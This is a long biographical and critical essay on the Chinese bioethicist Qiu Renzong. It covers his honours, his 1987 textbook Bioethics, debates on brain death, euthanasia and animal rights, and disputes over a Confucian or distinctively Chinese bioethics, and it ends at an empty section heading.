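# Qiu Renzong: from philosophy of science to Chinese bioethics and the ethics of AI

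## Career, posts and honours

Qiu Renzong (邱仁宗, born about 1932) is a Chinese philosopher who helped to found bioethics in China. He came to bioethics, the study of what ought to be done in medicine, the life sciences and health policy, from the philosophy of science. He worked mainly at the Institute of Philosophy of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences (CASS) and published the book *Bioethics* in 1987. He received a UNESCO prize in 2009 and an award from the Hastings Center, an American bioethics institute, in 2011. In August 2026, in his nineties, he was still commenting in the press on research ethics.

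### Some basic terms

Chinese bioethics grew out of medical ethics, the older study of doctors' duties. Both fields cover the care of individual patients, but bioethics also covers questions that a doctor's duties cannot settle, such as how a health ministry should allocate scarce kidneys or whether a laboratory may alter an embryo's genes.

In the essay *生命伦理学* ("Bioethics"), Qiu wrote that the field began in the United States in the 1960s and that Europe followed. He took the "life" in its Chinese name to mean mainly human life, though sometimes also animals, plants and even ecosystems. He regarded ethics as a normative study of how people should act, as distinct from a sociologist's study of how they do act. In *導言* ("Introduction"), Fan Ruiping (2010) summarised the scholar Bian Lin's explanation of why bioethics appeared when and where it did. On Bian's account, Western moral philosophy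 was already extending into questions of life and death when biology and medicine began to advance quickly, and the new techniques produced problems that the older medical ethics could not resolve.

Informed consent is a person's free decision to take part in research or treatment after learning and understanding what it involves. A patient who signs a form without understanding it, or who understands it but cannot refuse, has not given informed consent. For young children, a parent or guardian has to decide. *Analysis of ethics dumping and proposed solutions*, a paper on foreign researchers who take ethically doubtful studies to countries with weaker oversight, describes a well-known failure to obtain informed consent in China. In June 2008, a researcher from Tufts University in the United States enrolled 72 pupils at a primary school in Hunan province in a feeding study of Golden Rice,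 which is genetically modified to contain a precursor of vitamin A. Neither the children nor their guardians had given informed consent. Greenpeace exposed the study in 2012, and each child eventually received 80,000 yuan in compensation.

In *对话｜邱仁宗：临床研究参与者的安全永远是第一位* (2026), an interview with the Chinese news outlet Caixin after a child died in a gene-editing trial, Qiu complained that the ethics review committee had become a rubber stamp. Such a committee, which Americans call an institutional review board, is a group of scientists, ethicists, lawyers and laypeople that must approve research on people in advance. It is supposed to stop such a study before it begins, which it can do only if it is willing to refuse approval.

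### Birth, education and the link with medicine

The year of Qiu's birth is slightly uncertain. Ding (2010), in *Ethics prize goes to Chinese scientist*, a news report for the science and development site SciDev.Net, gave his age as 77 on 12 January 2010. By the Western count, he was therefore born between January 1932 and January 1933, which makes 1932 much more likely. Some reference works give about 1933, the year that the same age would imply under the traditional Chinese count, which makes a child one year old at birth.

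Qiu's education is much harder to establish. In their reports on the 2009 prize, neither Ding nor UN News, in *UNESCO honour Chinese professor with award for ethics in science*, named a university, a degree or a first job, or said when he joined the Institute of Philosophy. Both began with his senior post there.

There is no good evidence that Qiu had a medical degree, although some accounts mention training in medicine. Press coverage may have encouraged the idea. Ding's headline called Qiu a scientist, and UN News credited him with "scientific work" on life-sustaining technology, assisted reproduction, public health and cloning. These are standard subjects in bioethics, so UN News was probably describing Qiu's writing on ethics.

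Qiu's documented link with medicine is his post at the Centre for Bioethics at Peking Union Medical College, a leading medical school in Beijing, where he chaired the academic committee by January 2010. He held this post alongside his connection with CASS, and a 2015 article lists him at both the bioethics centre and the academy's applied ethics centre. Chairing an academic committee is scholarly work and requires no clinical qualification. The bioethics centre's executive director, Zhai Xiaomei, by contrast, graduated from a medical college before taking a doctorate in philosophy at CASS.

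### Philosophy of science after 1978

Philosophy of science had been a risky occupation in China before Qiu published on it. The physicist and historian Xu Liangying moved to the Institute of Philosophy, the same institute as Qiu's, in 1956 to work on it, according to the biographical note in Xu (2020), *科学•民主•理性* ("Science, Democracy, Reason"). In 1957 the authorities branded him a "rightist", and he went back to his home district and farmed for twenty years. In 1978 he resumed research at the Chinese Academy of Sciences, on the history of science and on Einstein.

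The reform period began that year. Reformers in the Communist Party had taken up the slogan that practice is the sole criterion for testing truth. On its face this is a thesis about evidence, but the reformers used it to deny that Mao's saying something could make it true. A philosopher who asked how scientists test their theories was therefore working close to the main political argument of the day.

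The field took its name, "dialectics of nature", from an unfinished manuscript by Friedrich Engels, and it covered much that Western universities would divide among several departments. The Chinese Academy of Sciences founded the *Journal of Dialectics of Nature* in 1979 as a general journal for the history and philosophy of science. Fan and Cohen's *Chinese Studies in the History and Philosophy of Science and Technology* later made a selection from its first years available in English. According to Tang's (2025) note on that volume, working scientists wrote on philosophical problems in cosmology and biology, while philosophers wrote on information and cognition, on Chinese medicine and homeostasis (a body's tendency to keep its internal state steady), and on mathematics and the *Yijing*, the ancient book of divination. Xu contributed an essay on the social functions of science and democracy.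 Tang presented the collection as a response to the policy of opening to the outside world, and as a sample of Chinese scholars' first original work in these fields.

Qiu's book on the philosophy of science, 科学方法和科学动力学 (*Scientific Method and the Dynamics of Science*), dates from the 1980s. Its title refers to two problems that Western philosophers had debated for decades.

The problem of method is how evidence bears on a theory. Karl Popper pointed out that no number of white swans proves that all swans are white, but one black swan refutes it. If theory T implies observation O, and O fails to occur, then T is false. But T almost never implies O without auxiliary assumptions A, for example about the instruments. A failed prediction therefore shows only that T and A cannot both be true, so a scientist who favours T can always reject A instead.

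"Dynamics" refers to how one theory replaces another. Thomas Kuhn argued in 1962 that scientists spend most of their time solving puzzles within a shared framework, or paradigm, and set failed predictions aside until so many accumulate that a rival framework takes over. Many readers worried that this made scientific change look like a change of allegiance. Imre Lakatos tried to preserve a standard of progress. He proposed judging a series of theories by whether each new version predicts facts that the last one did not, or merely patches the last one's failures.

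### The turn to bioethics

Ding credited Qiu with being the first Chinese scientist to introduce Western bioethical concepts, such as euthanasia and brain death, into the country. Qiu's reasons for taking up bioethics as a philosopher of science are not well documented, but he did tell Ding why the field matters. Developing countries need science and technology for their people's welfare, he said, but pursuing them raises ethical, legal and social problems even as it improves lives and strengthens the country. If left alone, those problems harm people and eventually hold back science itself. This last point is addressed to scientists and officials, and gives them a reason to care about ethics even if they only want progress.

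Qiu approached the two fields in somewhat similar ways. In *理解生命伦理学* ("Understanding Bioethics"), which grew out of a talk at the launch of a bioethics centre in Hong Kong, Qiu (2015) described five features of bioethics: it is normative, rational, practical, evidence-based and secular. At least two of these, rationality and evidence, would fit easily into a book on scientific method. It is a reasonable guess that his earlier work led him to the later work. The academy's applied ethics centre also ran the essay in the first issue of its newsletter, *应伦星空第一期*, directly after the editors' foreword.

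Qiu directed a bioethics programme at CASS, which for a time was the only institution in China with a postdoctoral position in the subject. By December 2009 he was an emeritus senior research fellow of the Institute of Philosophy. UN News reported that he had by then written more than 20 books and nearly 280 articles, and had drafted guidelines for researchers and policy-makers.

Retirement seems to have changed little for Qiu. Jia (2020), in *Research ethics*, listed him as a CASS bioethicist on a panel that also included the leader of a monkey-cloning programme and an AI scientist. In April 2025, Qiu published a 27-page conversation with Jure Zovko of the University of Zadar in Croatia. Zovko and Qiu's *Current Biethical Challenges A Conversation with Renzong Qiu* (the misspelling is in the published title) still gave the Institute of Philosophy as Qiu's address.

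### International roles and honours

Qiu's clearest international office was vice-president of the Asian Bioethics Association (ABA), the title under which he signed the *Closing Address* (2000) in the volume *Bioethics in Asia*. The "vital issue" he put to his colleagues was how bioethics would flourish in Asian soil. His example was Buddhism, whose sects had come to China from India about two thousand years earlier. The example is interesting because Buddhism arrived as a foreign teaching and became thoroughly Chinese.

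The first of Qiu's two main honours was UNESCO's Avicenna Prize for Ethics in Science for 2009. UNESCO set up the prize on Iran's initiative and named it after the eleventh-century Persian physician and philosopher Ibn Sina (Avicenna). Qiu received it in Paris on 18 December 2009, with a certificate, a gold medal and $10,000. Margaret Somerville, a citizen of Australia and Canada, had won in 2004 and Abdallah Daar of Oman in 2006. Ding reported that Qiu was the first winner from China.

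UNESCO gave two reasons for the prize, Qiu's research on the ethics of science and his public advocacy, and said that they had made him "a major figure both in the Chinese academic community and worldwide". Prize citations are usually generous, and the one colleague Ding quoted in support was Zhai, from the centre whose academic committee Qiu chaired. Still, the second reason shows that UNESCO was rewarding his public argument and his work drafting rules as well as his scholarship. Qiu preferred to talk about institutions, and told Ding that the establishment of bioethics in China had led to laws and regulations protecting the public, and that bioethicists had made remarkable contributions to this.

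In 2011 the Hastings Center gave its Henry Knowles Beecher Award to Qiu and Solomon Benatar, a South African physician and bioethicist. According to the Center's *Henry Knowles Beecher Award* page, the award honoured a lifetime's contribution to ethics and the life sciences, and a committee of the Center's fellows chose the nominees. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress, whose textbook of principles is probably the most widely used in bioethics, had won the award the year before.

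Beecher was a Harvard professor of anaesthesiology and, in 1976, the first recipient of the award. Ten years earlier he had published an article in a leading medical journal describing clinical studies that he called unethical. Researchers had exposed people to substantial risk, and sometimes harmed them, without adequately informing them. The article helped to launch bioethics in the United States, which made it natural to name the prize after Beecher.

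Historical research then showed that Beecher's own earlier drug experiments had used adults who had not consented. In a 2019 essay in the Center's journal, the bioethicist Jonathan Moreno urged the Center to reconsider honouring him. The board reviewed the published evidence, debated it at length and removed his name from the award. The Hastings Center's *The Bioethics Founders’ Award* page also says that Beecher never fully acknowledged how far some of his early research fell short of the standard he later defended.

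The first award under the new name went to the lawyer Patricia King in 2021. The name now honours the Center's co-founders, Daniel Callahan and Willard Gaylin, and the other scholars who built the field. The board also changed the criteria, giving more weight to the quality and influence of a person's work and less to a lifetime's service. The changes did not affect the 29 people who had already received the award. The Center lists them all, including Qiu, as recipients of the Founders' Award, which is why biographies of Qiu give the 2011 honour under two different names. *Hastings Center Recognizes Ezekiel J. Emanuel and Christine Grady* (2026) announced the latest recipients.

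## The 1987 book Bioethics and the start of the field in China

Qiu published *Bioethics* (生命伦理学) with Shanghai People's Press in 1987. It was the first book to explain Western bioethics systematically to Chinese readers, and it came out just as the subject was attracting public attention in China.

When *Bioethics* was published in 1987, academics in China had been discussing the subject for less than a decade. In the encyclopedia entry *Medical Ethics, History of South and East Asia*, Qiu and Jonsen (1995) dated contemporary Chinese bioethics from a 1979 conference on the philosophy of medicine in Guangzhou. A society from Qiu's own field, the Chinese Society for Dialectics of Nature, was one of the conference's two sponsors, so his move into bioethics may have been a smaller change than it seems. The philosophers, doctors and health administrators at the conference discussed the concept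 of death and whether euthanasia could be justified. They also discussed discrimination in health care, because during the Cultural Revolution hospitals had treated people labelled capitalists or reactionaries worse than workers, peasants and soldiers.

Qiu took up the first of these subjects almost at once, in a three-page 1980 article called "Concept of Death and Euthanasia". According to Jin Fenglin's survey of Chinese philosophy of death, many people before the reform period regarded Western research on death as decadent bourgeois thought, and few scholars dared to address the subject.

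Two legal cases then brought bioethics to the attention of journalists and legislators. The first, in 1986, concerned a mercy killing in Hanzhong, Shaanxi province. In the second, a year later, a Shanghai family refused to accept a baby boy conceived with donor sperm. In 1988 Qiu and colleagues organised the first national meetings on euthanasia, in Shanghai, and on reproductive technology, in Yueyang.

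Histories of the field tend to cite the 1987 book without summarising it. Most Chinese medical schools introduced ethics courses in the 1980s, and the topics of those courses give some idea of what such a book had to cover. According to Qiu and Jonsen, they included the doctor–patient relationship, euthanasia, genetics, experimentation, reproduction and health policy. In the same decade, Qiu also introduced Chinese readers to the four principles of American bioethics: respect for autonomy (a person's right to decide), beneficence (doing good), non-maleficence (not doing harm) and justice.

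### An extension of medical ethics

On page 6 of the book, Qiu described bioethics as an extension of medical ethics. Chinese medical ethics was then mostly about the doctor's character. The first modern Chinese book on the subject, published by the physician Song Guobin in 1933, combined Western professional duties with the Confucian virtues of humaneness and righteousness. Song asked doctors to treat poor patients for free when necessary, and to keep patients' secrets unless the patient agreed to disclosure, others were in danger or a criminal case required it. Under Mao, the standard text was his essay praising Norman Bethune, a Canadian doctor who had died while caring for Chinese soldiers. Both texts described how a good doctor behaves, but neither helped doctors decide whether a patient on a ventilator was dead.

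The American biochemist Van Rensselaer Potter, who coined the word "bioethics" around 1970, wanted a new and much broader field devoted to human survival and the quality of life, with ecology as much a part of it as medicine. Qiu's bioethics starts with the hospital ethics course, which is only a small part of the field Potter had in mind.

The contrast is easy to overstate, since most American bioethicists also ended up working on medicine and research, and Potter's meaning faded. Qiu's version was closer than Potter's to what they were doing. It was also practical, because an extension of medical ethics could use that field's existing courses, journals and teachers.

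Qiu's view seems to have widened later. In *中国发展生命伦理学之路* ("The Path of Bioethics in China"), Qiu (2012) included animal welfare and the environment among the things bioethics ultimately aims to protect.

### Definition, causes and method

The clearest short statement of Qiu's approach is his 2004 essay on bioethics as a new discipline, published in *Qiushi*, the Communist Party's main theoretical journal. He wrote it seventeen years after the book, and it may set out his ideas more neatly. Qiu defined bioethics as the systematic study of the ethical side of the life sciences and health care, including decisions, actions, policies and laws. Bioethicists use the theories and methods of ethics, and work across disciplines and cultures. Qiu called the field a branch of applied normative ethics. Others adopted the phrase, including Pei Sen (2010), who opened *儒道與生命倫理* ("Confucianism and Bioethics")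 with the same words and added that bioethics extends medical ethics.

Qiu traced the field's rise to three events. The first was the bombing of Hiroshima. Scientists had urged the American government to build the bomb to shorten the war, but had not foreseen the scale of the killing. Qiu also believed that survivors had passed on radiation-damaged genes, but long-term studies of their children have not clearly shown this. The second was the Nuremberg trial of Nazi doctors for experiments on prisoners. Qiu found it even more infuriating that the United States had shielded the Japanese army's Unit 731 because it wanted the unit's data on germ warfare. The third was Rachel Carson's *Silent Spring*, about pesticides that seemed safe because a single exposure did little harm, but that built up in living things over the years.

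*Silent Spring* fits awkwardly here. It is a good reason for Potter's kind of bioethics, but a less obvious one for an extension of medical ethics. Qiu presented the three events as background to the ethics of science in general, and then listed five causes closer to medicine:

- New techniques gave people power over genes, embryos and the brain.
- Medicine could replace natural processes of birth and death with artificial ones.
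- AIDS strained health systems and old attitudes.
- Rising costs forced governments to reform health care.
- Scandals came to light while civil rights movements were growing.

AIDS can explain only the field's growth, because doctors first described the disease in 1981, well after bioethics began.

Qiu's method starts by separating technical questions about what doctors or scientists *can* do from ethical questions about what they *should* do. For example, whether a study's design will give reliable results is a technical question, but whether the researchers must obtain informed consent is an ethical one, however good the design.

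A technique can create a new ethical question or reopen one that everyone had thought settled. To illustrate a new question, Qiu described a young woman who carries a mutation in the gene BRCA1 and has, by his figures, an 85% chance of breast or ovarian cancer. Should her doctors tell her, and should they advise her to have her breasts and ovaries removed now?

The next step is to set out the arguments for and against each possible answer. Only ethical arguments count. Some people defended human cloning by saying that nobody could stop it, and Qiu replied that nobody can stop many immoral things. An ethical argument has to show that an act follows or breaks a principle, or that its consequences are good or harmful. The principles in the essay are respecting persons, not harming them, benefiting them and treating them justly.

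Qiu did not want to derive the answers from a single theory. He thought that applying theories to real problems also tests them, and that some fail and none does well everywhere. This is how a philosopher of science might see it, but nobody can observe an ethical theory failing. When such a theory gives a repugnant answer, its defender can always say that the repugnance is mistaken.

In 2012 Qiu described the disagreement over method as one between "kite playing" and "bicycle riding", presumably meaning a focus on abstract theory versus attention to the practical situation at hand.

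### Brain death

Qiu used brain death as his example of a settled question that technology had reopened. A brain-dead patient has permanently lost all brain function, but a ventilator can keep the heart beating for a time. Such a patient is dead by a test of the brain but still alive by the traditional test, which is whether the heart has stopped.

The idea was politically suspect in China. As late as 1977, a writer in a medical periodical attacked it as bourgeois and reactionary, a way for Western doctors to get organs for transplantation. Qiu and Jonsen answered that transplantation was not widespread in China, and that the problem had arisen because hospitals were putting more and more dying patients on ventilators.

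In the 2004 essay, Qiu began with the doctor's duty to try to save a patient. Before ventilators, brain death quickly led to the death of the whole body, which ended the duty without anyone having to decide. Ventilators and artificial feeding can now postpone that death, but they cannot save the patient, and they use up scarce resources that might have cured somebody else. Qiu asked whether doctors should then stop and left the question open, though both considerations are reasons to stop.

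These two reasons do not show that the patient is dead. Treatment can be futile for a patient who is alive, and many living patients use scarce resources. Someone who accepted only these reasons could agree to switch off the ventilator and still think it wrong to remove a beating heart first, because that would kill the patient. To permit the removal, they would also have to believe that a person whose brain has permanently stopped working is dead. Doctors can establish that the brain has stopped, but they cannot test whether this should count as death. Qiu addressed that question too, asking in other work why people should stop using the heart to determine death, as they traditionally had.

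At the Shanghai meeting in 1988, all the doctors, ethicists and lawyers present endorsed the concept of brain death and followed criteria widely accepted in the West, such as those from Harvard. But in 1993 China still had no rule recognising brain death. The Ministry of Health later drafted diagnostic criteria and asked for comments. In *“脑死亡”立法的伦理学思辩* ("Ethical Thinking on Brain Death Legislation"), Zhu Min, Chen Shi and Chen Dong took this as a sign that serious preparation for a law had begun, but there was still no law in the early 2010s. Public resistance was a bigger obstacle than the science. The suspicion voiced in 1977 had outlasted the politics behind it, and many people held to the traditional test of death, trusted doctors less than before and worried about the link with transplantation.

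### Euthanasia and the Hanzhong case

The patient in the Hanzhong case was alive by any test. In June 1986, a woman with advanced liver disease fell into a coma in hospital. Her son asked a doctor to help her die and signed the prescription to take responsibility. The doctor prescribed chlorpromazine, a sedative, and she died early the next morning. Police arrested both men, and prosecutors charged them with intentional homicide.

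Wang Tangjia's *安乐死* ("Euthanasia") made the usual distinctions between active and passive euthanasia, based on whether someone intervenes in the process of dying, and between voluntary, non-voluntary and involuntary euthanasia, based on what the patient has asked for. The Hanzhong case was active and, since the woman was in a coma and had apparently asked for nothing, non-voluntary. That made it a much harder case than a conscious patient's request to stop treatment.

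Accounts of the case disagree. Qiu and Jonsen wrote that two of the woman's children had asked for an overdose of morphine, and that the Supreme Court cleared them in 1991 because the harm to her was minor when her death was inevitable. A fuller and probably more reliable chronology, which dates her admission, coma and death, puts the final acquittal in 1992, on the ground that liver disease, not the drug, directly caused her death. The first ground comes close to accepting that a person may sometimes hasten a death, while the second avoids the issue and leaves doctors without knowing what the law permits.

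Ethicists at the Shanghai meeting defended euthanasia on grounds of beneficence, autonomy and justice. The participants endorsed the right of terminally ill people to choose how they die, and encouraged living wills, in which people state their wishes in advance. The woman in Hanzhong does not seem to have had a living will, which might have made clear what she wanted.

Passive euthanasia caused less argument. Qiu and Jonsen described it as long established in Chinese medicine, and wrote that doctors had extended it "without qualm" to permanently comatose patients, severely impaired newborns and babies of very low birth weight. Babies cannot choose how to die, so autonomy cannot justify passive euthanasia for them. The justification has to rest on the patient's good or on the burden on others, and these can conflict.

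Active euthanasia remained disputed, although surveys in 1986 and 1988 found that most respondents would accept it in some circumstances. Members of the National People's Congress, China's legislature, later proposed laws to permit it, but none passed. One serious objection is that a patient may not consent freely when the family pays the bills and usually makes the decisions.

### Who founded the field?

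A Chinese writer was denouncing the idea of brain death in 1977, three years before Qiu's first article on death, so Ding's claim in *Ethics prize goes to Chinese scientist* that Qiu introduced both brain death and euthanasia to China cannot be literally true of brain death. Euthanasia was on the programme at Guangzhou in 1979, also before that article. Qiu has a better claim to have been the first to explain such ideas systematically to Chinese readers and present them as worth considering.

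Prominent members of the first generation of Chinese bioethicists included Qiu, Du Zhizheng, Peng Ruicong, He Zhaoxiong, Zhang Hongzhu, Li Benfu and Shi Dapu. Du's *An Outline of Medical Ethics* (1985), published two years before Qiu's book, was the first medical ethics textbook after the Cultural Revolution. He Zhaoxiong wrote a history of Chinese medical morality, and Zhang compiled Chinese and foreign codes of medical conduct. Li wrote a textbook that medical universities used widely. Shi worked in the editorial office of a leading journal in Xi'an. The journal's English abstracts, *J. Chinese Medical Ethics* (1995), include Shi's warning of an apparent moral crisis as medical technology advanced.

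Most of this work stayed close to the medical profession and its morals. Qiu brought in Western arguments and a philosopher's habit of questioning them. Ikezawa Masaru, in *現代的宗教性としての生命倫理* ("Bioethics as Modern Religiosity"), examined a 2007 book by Li Benfu and Li Xi and found that they derived respect for patients mainly from the doctor's responsibility to society. They also argued that severely impaired newborns should be allowed to die because of the burden on family and society. Qiu treated respect for persons as a principle in its own right. But Ikezawa also considered a strong concern with scarce medical resources typical of Chinese bioethics, and Qiu's argument about brain death shows the same concern.

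Bian Lin (2010), in *中國生命倫理學建構問題探論* ("On Constructing Chinese Bioethics"), gave a less flattering account of the early years. Bian wrote that scholars in the 1980s introduced bioethics in fragments, often second-hand, and folded it into a medical ethics that was itself half-formed. In Bian's view, scholars began to introduce the field systematically only in the 1990s, with Fan Ruiping's translation of *The Foundations of Bioethics* by the American philosopher H. Tristram Engelhardt. Bian did not discuss Qiu's 1987 textbook, a large omission because a textbook is hardly fragmentary. Still, Bian's criticism has some merit, because few readers could get the Western originals and most had to rely on Qiu's selection and judgement.

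It therefore seems fairer to call Qiu "a founder" than "the founder", and Qiu might well agree, since in 2012 Qiu too dated the field from the Guangzhou conference, not the 1987 book. Qiu's other distinctive contribution was to work in both directions between China and the English-speaking world, explaining Chinese medicine and its ethics in English-language journals from 1982 and later editing *Bioethics: Asian Perspectives* (2004), which includes essays on Confucian and Philippine ideas.

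In 2005 Zhai Xiaomei and Qiu published a new textbook, *Introduction to Bioethics* (生命伦理学导论), with Tsinghua University Press. A Chinese translation of Peter Singer's *Practical Ethics* came out the same year, and a translation of Engelhardt's second edition followed in 2006. Students could now check what Qiu told them against these books more easily than readers could in 1987.

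## Disputes over animal rights and a distinctively Chinese bioethics

Qiu became known for explaining Western moral ideas to Chinese readers, some of whom objected that these ideas did not belong in China. They raised this objection to his defence of animal rights in 2002, and it came up again in a longer debate over whether China needs its own bioethics.

### Animal rights

In 2002 Qiu published a paper arguing that China should recognise animal rights. The paper introduced the idea of speciesism, which means giving an animal's interests less weight merely because the animal is not human. The British psychologist Richard Ryder coined the word in 1970, and the Australian philosopher Peter Singer made it famous. Lee Shui-chuen's *儒家論動物權* ("Confucianism on Animal Rights") credited the word to Singer instead of Ryder.

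The case against speciesism rests on an analogy with racism. Skin colour makes no difference to how much a burn hurts, so it cannot justify caring less about somebody's burn, and the same is true of species if the animal can feel pain. People often answer that humans can reason and animals cannot, but newborn babies cannot reason either, and hardly anyone thinks this makes it acceptable to experiment on them. Anyone who defends giving animals' pain less weight therefore has to find a morally important trait that every human has and no animal has, or explain why species matters in itself.

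Singer concluded that similar interests deserve equal consideration, which does not mean equal treatment, since a pig has no interest in voting. The American philosopher Tom Regan went further and argued that many animals have rights, so people may not treat them merely as means. On his view, farming animals and experimenting on them must end, even if the animals are kept in comfortable conditions.

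Qiu rejected this abolitionist position as unrealistic and wanted China to recognise animal rights gradually. The country's farming industry was so large that no government was likely to close it on philosophical grounds. Li and Davey (2013), in *Culture, Reform Politics, and Future Directions*, reported that China slaughtered 489 million pigs in 2005, about half the world's total.

Still, gradualism is hard to reconcile with the language of rights. If a bear has a right not to spend its life in a cage while a company drains its bile, then a plan to end bile farming in thirty years lets companies violate that right for thirty years. Gradualism also conflicts with Qiu's own standards. In his 2004 essay he refused to count "nobody can stop it" as an ethical argument for human cloning, and "nobody can stop it yet" is not a much better argument for eating pigs. It may be a good reason to start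 with the worst cruelties, but it does not show that abolitionists have the wrong goal.

Qiu's paper came out as the subject was becoming a public issue. Li (2006), in *The evolving animal rights and welfare debate in China*, traced the debate to several widely reported incidents, including a college student's attack on five bears at Beijing Zoo with concentrated acid and a circus tiger's death from exhaustion. Li also listed a continuous influx of foreign ideas among the causes, and divided the participants into supporters and opponents of a change in policy.

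### Foreign and "anti-humanity"

Zhao Nanyuan, a professor at Tsinghua University in Beijing, attacked Qiu's paper, calling animal rights arguments foreign and "anti-humanity". These are separate charges, because a foreign idea can be good for people.

The charge that these ideas are foreign is partly true. In *Animal husbandry and food production in China and Europe*, Meijboom and Li found that Chinese advocates of animal welfare mostly cited modern Western philosophers, especially Singer. They also noted that classical Chinese has no obvious term for animal welfare, and that the Western distinction between welfare and rights is hard to express in Chinese terms.

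Concern for animals, though, is very old in China. A passage in the Daoist classic *Zhuangzi* expresses revulsion at horse trainers who brand, clip, bridle and starve their animals. Li and Davey concluded from such texts that China was among the first nations to advocate equality between species. That seems too strong, since they also conceded that most people could not understand the Daoist classics. Confucians also had reasons to be kind to animals. Lee explained that Kant thought cruelty to animals was wrong because it hardens people towards each other, whereas a Confucian thinks it is wrong because a decent person cannot bear the animal's suffering.

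None of this amounts to a theory of rights. Meijboom and Li wrote that Confucian benevolence towards animals needs no appeal to animal rights, because it starts from how a good person behaves. The philosopher Lei Ruipeng, who later wrote with Qiu, reached a similar view when she considered transplanting animal organs into people. She found in *中國文化視野中的人與動物關係問題* ("The Human–Animal Relationship from a Chinese Perspective") that Confucians value care for animals but allow people to use them when there is an ethical justification. Zhao could therefore have granted that kindness to animals is Chinese and still insisted that animal rights are not. But that would show only where the idea of animal rights came from. Buddhists brought the rule against killing animals from India, and few people would decide whether to follow it based on its origin.

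Confucian writers also made the charge of "anti-humanity". In the spring of 2006 a Chinese woman abused a cat, and the public outcry led to calls for an animal rights law. Wang Yungling (2007) replied in *對虐貓事件的儒家生命倫理學思考* ("Confucian Bioethical Reflections on a Case of Cat Abuse") that people's dealings with animals are not one of the relationships that make up morality. Wang argued that raising the status of animals harms humans by lowering theirs, and called proposals for such a law very dangerous.

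This treats moral status as a fixed quantity, so that whatever animals gain, people must lose. But people lose nothing worth having when a law forbids pouring acid on bears. Some conflicts are real, however, and a full ban on animal experiments would slow medical research and harm patients. Another reasonable worry is that the comparison with babies, which is meant to raise the standing of animals, could instead be used to lower the standing of babies or of people with severe mental disabilities. Qiu's gradualism answers the worry about research fairly well, since it does not require an immediate ban, but it does not answer the worry about disabled people.

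Any direct reply from Qiu to Zhao is hard to find. In *理解生命伦理学*, the 2015 essay on the five features of bioethics, Qiu listed what the field should ultimately protect: the health, well-being and rights of patients, research participants and vulnerable people, and the *welfare* of sentient research animals. He may have changed his mind about animal rights or simply chosen a less contentious word.

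### The case for a Chinese bioethics

Besides criticizing second-hand translations, Bian Lin argued that mainland Chinese bioethics had been defective from its formation, because scholars had transplanted it into a society that had not produced it. Drawing on Hegel, Bian held that a sound theory has to develop together with the history of its subject. In Bian's view, American bioethics had done so because the United States already had both the philosophy and the medical problems.

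At the end of the 1970s, the Cultural Revolution had only just ended, and medicine in China had not advanced far enough to create much demand for bioethics. Bian wrote that Chinese medical ethicists had borrowed their system from Soviet-style Marxist ethics and put the word "medical" in front. He wrote that they then added scraps of American bioethics and treated the borrowed ideas as their own.

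Bian did not name Qiu and explicitly declined to blame the scholars who had introduced the field. Bian instead blamed readers who mistook the first fragments for the whole subject and lost interest when fuller translations arrived. But Bian also wrote that the mainland had produced almost no bioethical work of lasting importance, a judgement that probably includes Qiu's work.

As history, this is partly right about 1979 and much less so about 1987. By then the Hanzhong mercy killing and the Shanghai dispute over donor sperm had given China bioethical problems of its own. An imported discipline can also succeed, as Chinese physicists could use mechanics without first rediscovering it from native sources. Bian answers that ethics differs because it depends on a people's culture, but whether it does is the point in dispute.

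Fan Ruiping, who teaches in Hong Kong and had translated Engelhardt, used Engelhardt's argument to defend that answer in *導言：中國生命倫理學* ("Introduction: Chinese Bioethics") (Fan 2012). The argument is that any morality detailed enough to guide doctors needs basic premises, and people disagree about them. A philosopher who tries to prove the premises by reason alone will assume what needs proving, argue in a circle or need further premises without end. Fan concluded that nobody can prove Western bioethics to everyone, and that calling its principles "universal values" is just self-promotion. Fan added that the West was a poor model because it was in a cultural crisis, with unaffordable welfare states and families breaking up.

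The Confucian alternative was based on virtue, with rights as a fallback to protect people's minimum interests when virtue fails. It also gave the family a much larger role in medical decisions. Fan discussed a paper by Guo Zhengrong, who had long experience of treating mental illness, on an American legal case about a psychiatric patient. Guo objected that American bioethicists treat a competent patient's decision as final even when it is plainly bad for her, and tend to suspect her relatives of having conflicting interests. Members of a Confucian family have both a duty and a right to decide together, provided they do not go against the patient's medical good.

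Fan did not name Qiu either. The argument from Engelhardt is serious, but it works equally well against Confucian ethics, whose premises also lack a proof that everyone must accept. Fan could agree and say that people always have to start from the morality they have inherited. But many Chinese people have inherited a mixture of moralities. A patient in Shanghai who wants to decide about her own treatment will want a better reason to defer to her brothers than that Confucian ethics is Chinese. It is also a little odd that a case against importing Western philosophy depends so heavily on two Western philosophers, Hegel and Engelhardt.

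### Qiu's reply

Qiu's 2015 essay comes closest to an answer, though it names neither Bian nor Fan. Most of its examples come from conference talks, manuscripts he had refereed and a thesis defence he had attended. The essay is based on a talk given in Hong Kong, where much of the movement for a Chinese bioethics was active.

The five features that Qiu claimed for bioethics exclude some of the work done under its name. Bioethics is normative, so a survey of people's opinions is not enough. It is also rational, so its conclusions need arguments. Qiu recalled a speaker at a 1997 congress in Tokyo who defined bioethics as love of life, and delegates who asked whether they must love mosquitoes and scorpions. "Practical" means that bioethicists try to solve actual problems, and "informed by evidence and experience" means that they must first know the facts. For example, one has to know what is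 in a syringe to judge whether a doctor is right to give the injection. Qiu distinguished this from "evidence-based bioethics" because norms carry values and, in his view, what ought to be cannot be logically derived from what is.

The last feature, secularity, bears most directly on the dispute. Qiu called "Christian bioethics" a contradiction in terms, because Christians start from faith in God and ethics depends on reason. He put "Confucian bioethics" in the same sentence and said that such projects lose touch with reality and become moral preaching. This comparison is hasty, because a Confucian who argues that families make better decisions than lone patients does not appeal to God, and the claim is open to evidence and argument.

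Qiu was more persuasive in criticizing what he called playing the culture card (打文化牌), the idea that Chinese bioethicists could contribute only by drawing on Chinese culture because Westerners had already covered everything else. He was happy to use traditional ideas where they helped, but he complained that people who played the culture card often misread the classics, ignored the problem in front of them and knew little about modern medicine. One student had found unfairness in China's health insurance and concluded that the system should follow Confucianism, because Confucians oppose unfairness. Qiu replied that Confucians had openly defended inequality, and that by the student's logic China should follow liberalism.

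Others opposed organ sales by quoting Confucius's remark that a gentleman is not a vessel (器). The character 器 also appears in the Chinese word for "organ", but Qiu pointed out that the remark has nothing to do with organs. He added that even if Confucius had forbidden selling organs, this would not be an argument against it, and bioethicists would still have to supply one.

This is his central argument, and it applies to any authority, including Western ones. It does not fully answer Engelhardt, because an independent argument also needs premises. Qiu's best reply is probably reflective equilibrium, the method he recommended in the same essay, in which people adjust their rules and their intuitions about cases until these fit each other and the facts. This method doesn't require anyone to prove a first premise. But people who start from different intuitions may reach different conclusions,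 and Fan would expect the Chinese and the Americans to do so.

### The Nuremberg Code argument

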